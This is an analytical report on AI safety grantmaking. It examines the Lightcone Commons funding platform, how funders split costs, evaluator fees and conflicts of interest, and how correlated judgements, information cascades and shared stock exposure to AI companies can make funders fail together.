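A funder's share depends on how much it gives in that round, and it can give the rest of its money elsewhere. If A puts only $1 million of its $3 million through the platform and gives $2 million directly to its own favourites, A and B each pay $200,000 for the shared project. A saves $100,000 on the project and, at the standard rates, another $100,000 in fees.

A funder may do this for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to try the platform with a small sum, but the effect on the bill is the same. *Lightcone Commons* lists the amounts funders had tentatively planned for the first round, about $24.3 million in all. The right-hand column shows what each would pay towards a $500,000 project that all of them wanted.

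| Funder | Tentative amount | Share of a $500,000 project |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M | $206,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M | $103,000 |
| An anonymous donor | $3M or more | $62,000 |
| Another anonymous donor | $2M or more | $41,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M | $41,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2M | $41,000 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 | $4,000 |
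| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 | $2,000 |

Tallinn would pay twice as much as Moskovitz, although Moskovitz is the main source of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026. If the rule counted everything a funder gave to AI safety, Moskovitz would pay for most of every grant he shared. But the platform can check only the money that passes through a round, and would have to rely on funders to report the rest accurately.

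Splitting the cost appeals to small donors. Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, could put $4,000 toward a large project and keep nearly all of his $200,000 for things the other funders had missed.

Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on the platform finding another $10 million. The other planned contributions came to $14.3 million, or $9.3 million without Moskovitz, so Moskovitz could have put Tallinn's money in doubt by pulling out. The condition worked like a matching pledge for the whole round, giving each of the other funders a reason to take part, but it also made the round depend heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

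### Following an evaluator, and what it costs

Seven evaluators had signed up by the July announcement. Besides Habryka and Mowshowitz, they were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, the fund manager Caleb Parikh and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Funders can bring their own evaluators, who may use a pseudonym. Habryka must select any others.

Habryka estimates that taking part requires two or three hours for a funder who already trusts an evaluator, about 10 hours for one who first needs to read the evaluators' reasoning and watch their debates, and about 50 hours for one who wants to pick projects directly. Most busy donors will presumably choose an evaluator. They may therefore still have to decide whom to trust, but the platform at least lets them compare several people judging the same applications.

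Funders pay fees of 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform. Habryka offers lower rates to funders who give large amounts. On the $20 million expected in a single round, the full fees would be $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for Lightcone, so one round would bring in more than Lightspeed needed for a year. The platform charges its fee even when funders send the money themselves. In return it checks recipients, signs contracts and can pay individuals and companies as well as charities.

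The 2% is generous for the field. If seven evaluators shared $400,000 equally, each would earn about $57,000. Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and another 20–30 hours on each round, so someone who does the minimum would earn roughly $800 an hour. Good pay should attract people who would not otherwise evaluate grants, which matters because grantmakers are scarce.

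However, it rewards evaluators for attracting money, regardless of what the grants achieve. An evaluator who advises a funder to keep half its budget because the current applications are weak loses half the fee. SFF's imaginary "hold" applicant made it easy to recommend saving money, and the new platform could pay evaluators as much for that advice as for recommending a grant.

Mowshowitz worried instead that controlling other people's money would distort what friends and colleagues were willing to tell him. He had become less concerned because this had not happened at SFF, but he planned to watch for it.

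### What changed from SFF

Recommenders at SFF have to skim every application and attend meetings. Habryka dropped both requirements for Lightcone Commons, along with the specialist tracks and the extra weight for matching pledges. Its applicants also don't need a speculation grant to enter on equal terms.

The lighter duties should ease the overload that recommenders faced at SFF. Mowshowitz planned to limit his Lightcone Commons order to projects within his main interests. But SFF required at least one recommender to investigate each application. Lightcone Commons has no such requirement, so an unusual project that falls outside everyone's interests may go unexamined.

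This makes the initial screening more important. Lightcone's staff read every application as it arrives, tag it by subject and give it several ratings from one to five stars. They also attach a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. An evaluator with 25 hours and hundreds of applications will be tempted to start with the five-star ones. A reader of the announcement asked whether the staff would check only that applications were clear and complete, or would judge projects by their own criteria before the evaluators saw them. The answer matters because staff who judged projects this way could affect which ones were considered carefully, even though they were not officially evaluators.

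A commenter who had been through SFF with a matching pledge welcomed the change to matching, but said it would be odd for a grant from Coefficient to unlock more of Moskovitz's money through the platform. Habryka does not expect many applicants to ask for matching. If they do, evaluators will decide for themselves how much new money a pledge would bring in.

Funders who want to concentrate on one subject can use Lightcone Commons to attract new applicants in that subject without keeping them from other funders. For example, Ought sponsors an entry point called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, and anyone who applies through it also enters the main round.

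### Applying, and waiting for an answer

Applicants answer four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. They write in a shared document that they can still edit after submitting it. Evaluators may also recommend organisations that have not applied.

An organisation can submit several applications, but it should be able to carry out all the proposed projects at once, because different funders might otherwise pay for two that exclude each other. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* also explains that funders, evaluators and people with budgets for fast grants can see each application by default, and may show it to outside references. Applicants can leave sensitive details out of the form and give them only to evaluators who ask.

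Habryka plans four rounds a year. Applications for the first closed on August 23, with recommendations due around October 23, and later applicants were to hear by about January 23, 2027. One reader calculated that applicants could wait two to five months, longer than at several other funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline and that the average wait would fall to about two months after that round. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions typically taking two or three weeks.

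For urgent projects, funders can give individuals a budget for direct grants, much like SFF's speculation grants except in how the budget refills. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and funders allocate the project $30,000 in the next round, $10,000 goes back to the grantor and the project receives the other $20,000. Funders can also repay part of a grant if the project narrowly missed the cut, so that grantors don't avoid every uncertain project. Habryka limited direct grants in the first round, but he wants most successful applicants to get some money this way within a week or two.

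Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An independent researcher in India suggested that Lightcone could instead pay for research under an ordinary service contract, which Indian rules on foreign donations appear to allow. Habryka said he would look into it.

### The first round

Habryka expected funders to give around $20 million in the first round, with a range of $15–25 million. By mid-November 2026 the platform had settled the grants and posted a report on them.

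Funders appear to have given more than twice what Habryka had expected and nearly twice the tentative total in July. In its November 1 bulletin, Manifund projects that $45 million will pass through the platform in 2026. Almost all of this would have to come from the first round and any direct grants, because the second round will not finish until January. If that projection is right, the overshoot would make the platform as hard for other funders to plan around as SFF.

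Outsiders may also find it harder to learn who paid for what than with SFF, which publishes each funder's contribution to each grant. On Lightcone Commons, funders choose whether to make their grants public. Evaluators can also publish their orders, including how much of each recommendation the round paid for. A non-member donor who wants to avoid duplicating another funder's grant may have to ask the applicant.

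Mowshowitz remained interested after the round. He did not have time to update his yearly guide to non-profits, so he made Lightcone Commons a focus of his giving advice instead in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026).

### Lightcone's own interest in the money

Lightcone Infrastructure runs Lightcone Commons and also asks the platform's funders for money. In SFF's 2026 main round, Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave Lightcone Infrastructure about $3.7 million. They also accounted for $15 million of the $24.3 million planned for the platform's first round.

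Lightcone has several ways to influence where the money goes. Its staff rate the applications, and Habryka picks most of the evaluators and is one himself. Its staff can also read the plans and budgets of organisations that compete with Lightcone for donors. None of this means that anyone has misused the position, but an applicant who thought LessWrong was a poor use of money might hesitate to say so in public while Lightcone was rating their application.

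Other evaluators have similar conflicts. At least five of the first seven work for or helped found an organisation that raises donations. Two of the five are connected to MIRI. Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a policy group that was trying to raise $650,000 in December 2026. Unlike SFF's conflict-of-interest rules, Habryka's announcement does not restrict which organisations evaluators may recommend.

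Under the stated safeguards, funders can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing any money, bring their own evaluators, ignore Habryka's recommendations and leave at any time. Nobody, including Lightcone, can veto another funder's grant. Lightcone may refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money itself. Habryka also plans to release the code within a few months, so that dissatisfied funders could run their own copy.

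These protections are good for funders, who can always take their money elsewhere, but they do less for applicants, who cannot opt out of the staff's ratings or see how an evaluator ranked them against the evaluator's own employer. Lightcone could address much of this with little effort if Habryka left Lightcone out of his own ranking, other evaluators did the same with their employers, and the platform published every grant to an organisation connected to an evaluator.

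Some people have questioned whether Lightcone should be doing this. When it first listed moving money at scale among its plans, a board member of Manifund, which runs a competing platform, said they would rather see new funding projects housed at Manifund. They admitted they were biased and thought two organisations with different visions might be better than one. A reader of Mowshowitz's post was puzzled that a group that seemed to risk bankruptcy every year was offering to coordinate everyone else's giving, and thought the whole field would suffer if it failed.

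The risk to funders' money looks small, because they keep it until a round ends and can pay recipients directly. A closure in the middle of a round would hurt applicants more, since they would have waited months without getting an answer. The platform's fees may make a closure less likely. Lightcone said it needed about $2 million to operate normally in 2026, and fees from four $20 million rounds a year would bring in up to $2.4 million, before the cost of running the platform. Lightcone would then depend less on grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz, but more on their continuing to give through the platform.

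## Whether coordinated funders make the same mistakes

On Lightcone Commons, two funders who follow the same evaluator share that evaluator's mistakes. Funders can also share mistakes without a platform, because they know the same people and watch each other's grants. If one funder wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, but this doesn't help if the second funder makes the same mistake.

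### How shared errors add up

Suppose five funders each have a 40% chance of missing a good project. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If they always judge alike, all five miss it 40% of the time, so applying to all five gives the project no better chance than applying to one.

Real funders fall in between. If they share one view with probability s and otherwise judge independently, the chance that all five miss the project is 0.4s + 0.4⁵(1 − s), or about 20% when s is 0.5. The table gives the chance that every funder misses the project.

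| How often they share one view | 2 funders | 5 funders | 13 funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| A quarter of the time | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Half the time | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Always | 40% | 40% | 40% |

After the first few funders, adding more helps little unless the new ones think differently. If funders share a view half the time, going from five to thirteen lowers the chance that they all miss by only half a percentage point. Five funders who share a view a quarter of the time do much better than thirteen who share a view half the time.

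Shared views have the opposite effect on harmful projects, since a single funder is enough to start one. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one pays for it is 41%. That chance falls to 25% if they share a view half the time and to 10% if they always agree. Agreement therefore weakens the unilateralist's curse even if no funder's judgement improves.

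In this example, moving from independent views to views shared half the time raises the chance of losing a good project by 19.5 percentage points and lowers the chance of funding a harmful one by 15.5 points. Independent views are better unless the harmful projects would do at least a quarter more harm in total than the good ones would do good. That seems unlikely for most research grants, but it could be true of work with dangerous information.

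### How one decision can settle the rest

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explains how a group can go wrong even when everyone in it reasons correctly. In an information cascade, people decide one after another and see what those before them chose, but not why. At some point it becomes sensible for each person to ignore their own judgement and copy the earlier choices.

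Suppose half of all projects are good, each funder's own assessment is right 70% of the time, and a funder whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. A good project might then fail as follows:

1. Funder A misjudges the project and rejects it. The chance of this is 30%.
2. Funder B knows about the rejection. If B also thinks the project is bad, B rejects it. If B likes it, the two opinions cancel out and B tosses a coin. Overall, B rejects it 65% of the time.
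3. Funder C likes the project, but A judged it bad and B probably did too. C correctly puts the chance that it is good at 43%, and rejects it.
4. Funder D learns nothing from C, who would have rejected the project either way. D is therefore in the same position as C, and so is everyone after D.

Two early grants can similarly lead later funders to support a bad project. In a long line of funders, the cascade settles on the wrong decision about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% error rate of one funder working alone. If eleven funders judged the project independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 8% of the time.

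A cascade starts even sooner if the first funder is known to be better informed. If A is right 80% of the time, B should copy A's rejection even if B likes it, because the project has only a 37% chance of being good. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, is the most likely to start a cascade this way.

Unlike the people in this model, funders can ask each other for reasons. Cascades are also fragile. Since everyone knows the later decisions were copies, a little new public evidence can change them. An applicant who publishes a good result, or a funder who explains a dissenting view, may therefore have a large influence.

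There is little direct evidence of how often AI safety funders copy one another. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) referred two grants to other funders between January 2022 and April 2023. Its acceptance rate suggests that it considered roughly 870 applications over that period. Funders usually publish their grants and keep their rejections private, so copying is more likely to bring extra money to a project that already has some than to spread a rejection. For example, two Manifund regrantors followed Evan Hubinger in supporting Timaeus. But donors may also treat the lack of a well-known supporter as a bad sign, which hurts new applicants even if nobody has rejected them.

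A shared entry requirement can also lead funders to make the same mistakes, even if they don't copy each other. Nearly all the applications that SFF's recommenders evaluate already have a speculation grant. If every speculator overlooks a project, the twelve recommenders will probably never consider it, however different their own views are.

### The same people in several places

The table lists some of the people who have evaluated applications or directed grants for more than one of these programmes. It leaves out anyone who did so anonymously.

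| Person | SFF | Other programmes | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Recommender, speculator | LTFF, AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Lightspeed Grants | Evaluator |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Recommender in four rounds, speculator | – | Evaluator |
| Nate Soares | Recommender in 2025 | – | Evaluator |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Speculator | – | Evaluator |
| Caleb Parikh | – | LTFF | Evaluator |
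| JueYan Zhang | Speculator | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, adviser to Schmidt Sciences | – |
| Adam Gleave | – | LTFF, Manifund | – |
| Evan Hubinger | – | LTFF, Manifund | – |

At least five of the first seven evaluators at Lightcone Commons had already directed money for SFF or the LTFF. Habryka has helped distribute more than $150 million through the four earlier programmes listed in his row.

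Some overlap is unavoidable if Hazell is right that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Overlap also lets someone who sees an application for the second time correct an earlier mistake. But an applicant who fails to convince Habryka or Mowshowitz at SFF may meet the same person again at Lightcone Commons.

When Mowshowitz introduced the platform, he warned new donors about cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". He saw the S-process as a remedy, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough for a grant. That works best when the recommenders differ from one another. By his account, most of the other recommenders in the 2021 round thought largely in effective altruist terms, and only one shared many of his doubts about the movement. Applicants did better if they fitted a familiar cause and could tell a standard story about their impact.

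Lack of time makes this worse. Mowshowitz wrote that in the 2024 and 2025 rounds "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Two recommenders who both rely on an applicant's reputation can make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

SFF keeps bringing in new recommenders. Those for 2026 include Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, and Scott Alexander, who runs his own grant programme and announced the appointment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. The three recommenders on the Fairness Track in 2025 included Irene Solaiman, a policy specialist at the AI company Hugging Face.

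However, new recommenders have little effect if the funder gives them little money to direct. The Fairness recommenders made up a quarter of the 2025 panel but directed only $1.8 million, about 5% of the total. Jaan Tallinn may have had good reasons for this, but it means his own preferences limit how much a varied panel can achieve.

### The same money behind several funders

Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz each fund several of the field's grantmakers. Besides supporting SFF and Lightspeed, Tallinn gave $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 to Longview and $90,000 to Manifund in SFF's 2024 round. Moskovitz's main grantmaker, Coefficient, supported the LTFF for years.

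The funders who had signed up for Lightcone Commons by July 2026 therefore look more varied than they are. Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund accounted for $19 million of the $24.3 million planned, or 78%. The two funds also have other donors and choose their own grants, so no single opinion determines where all this money goes. But if Tallinn and Moskovitz both lost interest in a kind of work, several apparently separate funders could have less to give applicants.

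### Where SFF's tracks disagreed

SFF's 2025 round gives a rare view of how several groups divided their money among the same applicants. The tracks differed most on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1,245,000 from the Main Track and $26,000 from the Freedom Track. PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track.

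MIRI is a poor example of disagreement, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names six Main Track recommenders, and two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, are leaders of MIRI. SFF's conflict-of-interest rules would have stopped them from funding it, leaving only four recommenders who could.

The next table groups all 88 grants in the round by which tracks contributed to them. The amounts include money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, the simulated participant that averages everyone's curves.

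| Tracks that contributed | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Main only | 11 | $2.9M |
| Freedom only | 19 | $2.1M |
| Fairness only | 3 | $0.5M |
| Two tracks | 46 | $24.6M |
| All three | 9 | $4.3M |

Only one track supported 33 of the grants (38%), which were mostly small and made up 16% of the money. For another 18, one track provided at least 90% of what the tracks gave. These 51 grants total about $16.5 million, nearly half the round's money. Many applicants would have received much less, or nothing, without the one track that provided most or all of their support.

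These figures overstate how much the tracks disagreed. Recommenders take turns and count what their colleagues have already given, so someone who likes a project may add nothing because it already has enough. A zero in the table can mean that a track's recommenders disliked a project, had no time to look at it, or thought it no longer needed funding.

The Main Track contributed to 60 of that year's roughly 120 applications, and the Freedom Track contributed to 71. They had 46 grants in common, compared with the 36 or so expected if both had chosen at random. As a rough measure of agreement, this gives a correlation of about 0.36, where 1 means that the tracks always made the same choice.

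That correlation cannot be used directly in the formula for shared errors. Two careful judges will often agree because a project really is good or bad, and the table does not show which of SFF's choices were right. Turn-taking also hides some of the agreement.

SFF has better, unpublished evidence. It keeps the first and final versions of each recommender's curves, and recommenders are free to share their own. The first versions would show how much recommenders agreed before most of their discussions, and comparing the two would show whose opinions changed. If SFF also checked how the projects turned out a few years later, it could start to distinguish good shared judgement from shared mistakes.

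### How often science reviewers agree

Researchers have studied agreement among grant reviewers much more closely in science. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for cancer research. The NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after the applicants revised them.

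Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers of the same application on its score or on its strengths and weaknesses. Two ratings of the same application were no closer than ratings of two different ones, so an applicant's score depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

But all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers are likely to disagree most when the differences are small. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee (2021) analysed real NIH reviews, and reviews from another organisation, of proposals across the full range of quality. Reviewers agreed to some extent across the whole range, but measured agreement often fell to zero when only the best proposals were included.

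If this is also true of AI safety, funders will agree about which applications are hopeless and disagree about which of the promising ones deserve money. Their errors would then be fairly independent among the promising applications, where a second opinion is most valuable. But low agreement may mean either that reviewers notice different strengths or that their scores are mostly noise, and a single reviewer's enthusiasm is a useful guide only in the first case.

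Discussion also affects reviewers' independence. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier and colleagues had four panels discuss and score the same applications. Members of each panel agreed more after talking, but the panels then differed more from one another. Each panel seems to have settled on its own standard, partly through comments about what a given score should mean.

This is a good reason to keep some panels separate. The twelve recommenders in an SFF round have less independent opinions once they have talked, but a second panel that never met them could still disagree. Lightcone Commons could be that second panel for applicants who have been through SFF, though it is currently only partly separate because Mowshowitz evaluated for both in 2026.

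NIH reviewers also come from a very large profession. AI safety evaluators are more likely to know each other and the applicants, so they may well share more errors than the reviewers in these studies.

### When Good Ventures withdrew in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Moskovitz, announced that it would stop funding a few smaller areas and did not expect to enter new ones soon. These areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It did not publish a full list, but people in the affected fields reported that it was leaving the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, and community building among rationalists.

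A change that was small relative to Good Ventures' total giving had a large effect on these fields. The couple gave more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and 5% of that would be $30 million, close to the total SFF recommended in 2025. Other donors had often left these areas to Open Philanthropy because it was so large. When one funder supports most of a field, its change of mind has the same effect as several funders making the same choice at once.

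Other funders filled some of the gaps. In 2025 Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, a foundation that had not been a major AI safety funder, set up the Digital Sentience Consortium, a programme on digital minds. The EA Animal Welfare Fund asked its donors for more money to support work on neglected animals. These funders could act because their priorities already differed from Good Ventures'.

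After losing Open Philanthropy's support, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist website LessWrong, turned to SFF and a public fundraiser. SFF recommended $1.31 million in 2025, and the fundraiser narrowly passed the amount Lightcone expected to need to stay open.

Two years after the announcement, some of Moskovitz's money returned, through a different funder, to one of the areas that Good Ventures had reportedly left. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he gave Lightcone $3.01 million through SFF in 2026. In the same year, he gave $10 million to MIRI, another organisation close to the rationalists.

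Most of the money Moskovitz gave through SFF does not follow this pattern. Lightcone's grant was about 10% of his $29 million. He also gave $896,000 to SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, $771,000 to FAR.AI and $306,000 to Apollo Research. All three work in fields that Coefficient has continued to support. Good Ventures' withdrawal makes some of his SFF grants surprising, but it does not explain why he joined the round.

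Moskovitz may have changed his mind about the rationalists, or may be happier to support them when independent recommenders choose the grants. Either way, Coefficient's usual process was not going to fund Lightcone, and SFF's process led him to fund it. This is good evidence that a second process can correct a blind spot even when the same person pays for both. The correction took two years, though, and an organisation with fewer supporters than Lightcone might have closed in that time.

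### When funders depend on the same shares

Funders with good judgement can also fail together if their money depends on the same companies. FTX's collapse quickly stopped the grants of more than 100 regrantors. AI safety increasingly depends on the success of AI companies, so *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely these companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years.

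One commenter on Chen's questions reported that the AI model Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said they would have guessed higher. Another said that some Anthropic employees think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. In that case, donors with no AI shares would also have less to give.

The main donors are exposed to different degrees:

- Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and is one of its biggest shareholders, according to Shapira.
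- Tuna and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Their stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, a small part of a fortune of more than $20 billion. It has probably grown a lot since.
- The OpenAI Foundation depends heavily on its stake in OpenAI.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company listed in November 2026, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

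Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. At the company's opening value of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. An 80% fall in that value would reduce the fund to $15 billion and the co-founders' promised gifts to about $22 billion. This would still be far more than AI safety receives today, but an organisation that had expanded expecting the larger sums would be in trouble.

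The arithmetic is the same as for shared errors. Suppose a research group has five backers, each with a 10% chance of stopping its grants in the next two years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five stop is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same share price, that chance is 10%. A wider mix of funders protects the group only if their money comes from different sources.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of donations, about $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they can't protect their planned donations against a fall in the share price before then. The article also reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's models, relies on a $36 million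 grant from Coefficient.

Another of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is fair for new projects, but existing groups would still have salaries to pay. Chen also raised the possibility that the government would shut down Anthropic in favour of another developer. Donors with Anthropic shares would then lose much of their money while AI continued to advance and the field most needed funding.

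Shared investments may also affect judgement, since donors who own part of Anthropic might be reluctant to support work that would slow it down. Tuna said the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Tallinn supports legal limits on AI development that could reduce the value of his shares, so he at least does not seem to be protecting his investment.

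### What shared judgement prevents

Sharing information can also make funders more accurate, which the example of the five funders left out. Suppose they share everything they know and always reach the same decision, but now miss 15% of good projects and approve 3% of harmful ones. Five independent funders would together miss 1% of good projects and fund 41% of harmful ones. Sharing is then better if the harm from the harmful projects would be at least 37% of the benefit from the good ones. Without the gain in accuracy, the harm had to be at least 125% of the benefit.

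The LTFF benefited in this way when it asked another funder why they had rejected an applicant. If the LTFF had decided independently, it might have made a mistake that the other funder had avoided.

Pooled funds are one way to share this kind of knowledge. *Should you donate through funds*, which Longview published with suryanshm, aog and Sim (2025), argues that full-time grantmakers can gather more information than individual donors, keep track of details and act quickly, and that pooling solves coordination problems between donors. Longview runs such funds, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for donors who would otherwise do little research. It is weaker if most donors choose the same fund.

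Funders may also agree because a project is good. SFF, Coefficient and Manifund's regrantors all supported Timaeus, and all three of SFF's tracks contributed to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The later funders may have copied the earlier ones or recognised the same quality. Asking them whether they had formed an opinion before hearing about the other grants would help distinguish these explanations.

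Open Philanthropy has tried to find out which technical grants it was missing, and Favaloro's remark about how few excellent projects were ready for funding came from those attempts. This is some evidence that good projects do not often go unnoticed. But if Open Philanthropy searched using its usual standards, it would probably have passed over the same projects again. A better test would be to give a sample of rejected applications to evaluators from outside the field's usual circles, without telling them about the earlier decisions.

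Even that test would miss organisations that nobody has founded. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups work on AI safety policy in Washington, and that most of them share "a narrow strand of tactical thinking". New donors would have to either give these groups more than they can use well or keep their money. If funders have supported only one approach for years, people with other ideas may not have bothered to apply, and five independent funders reading the same applications would all miss them.
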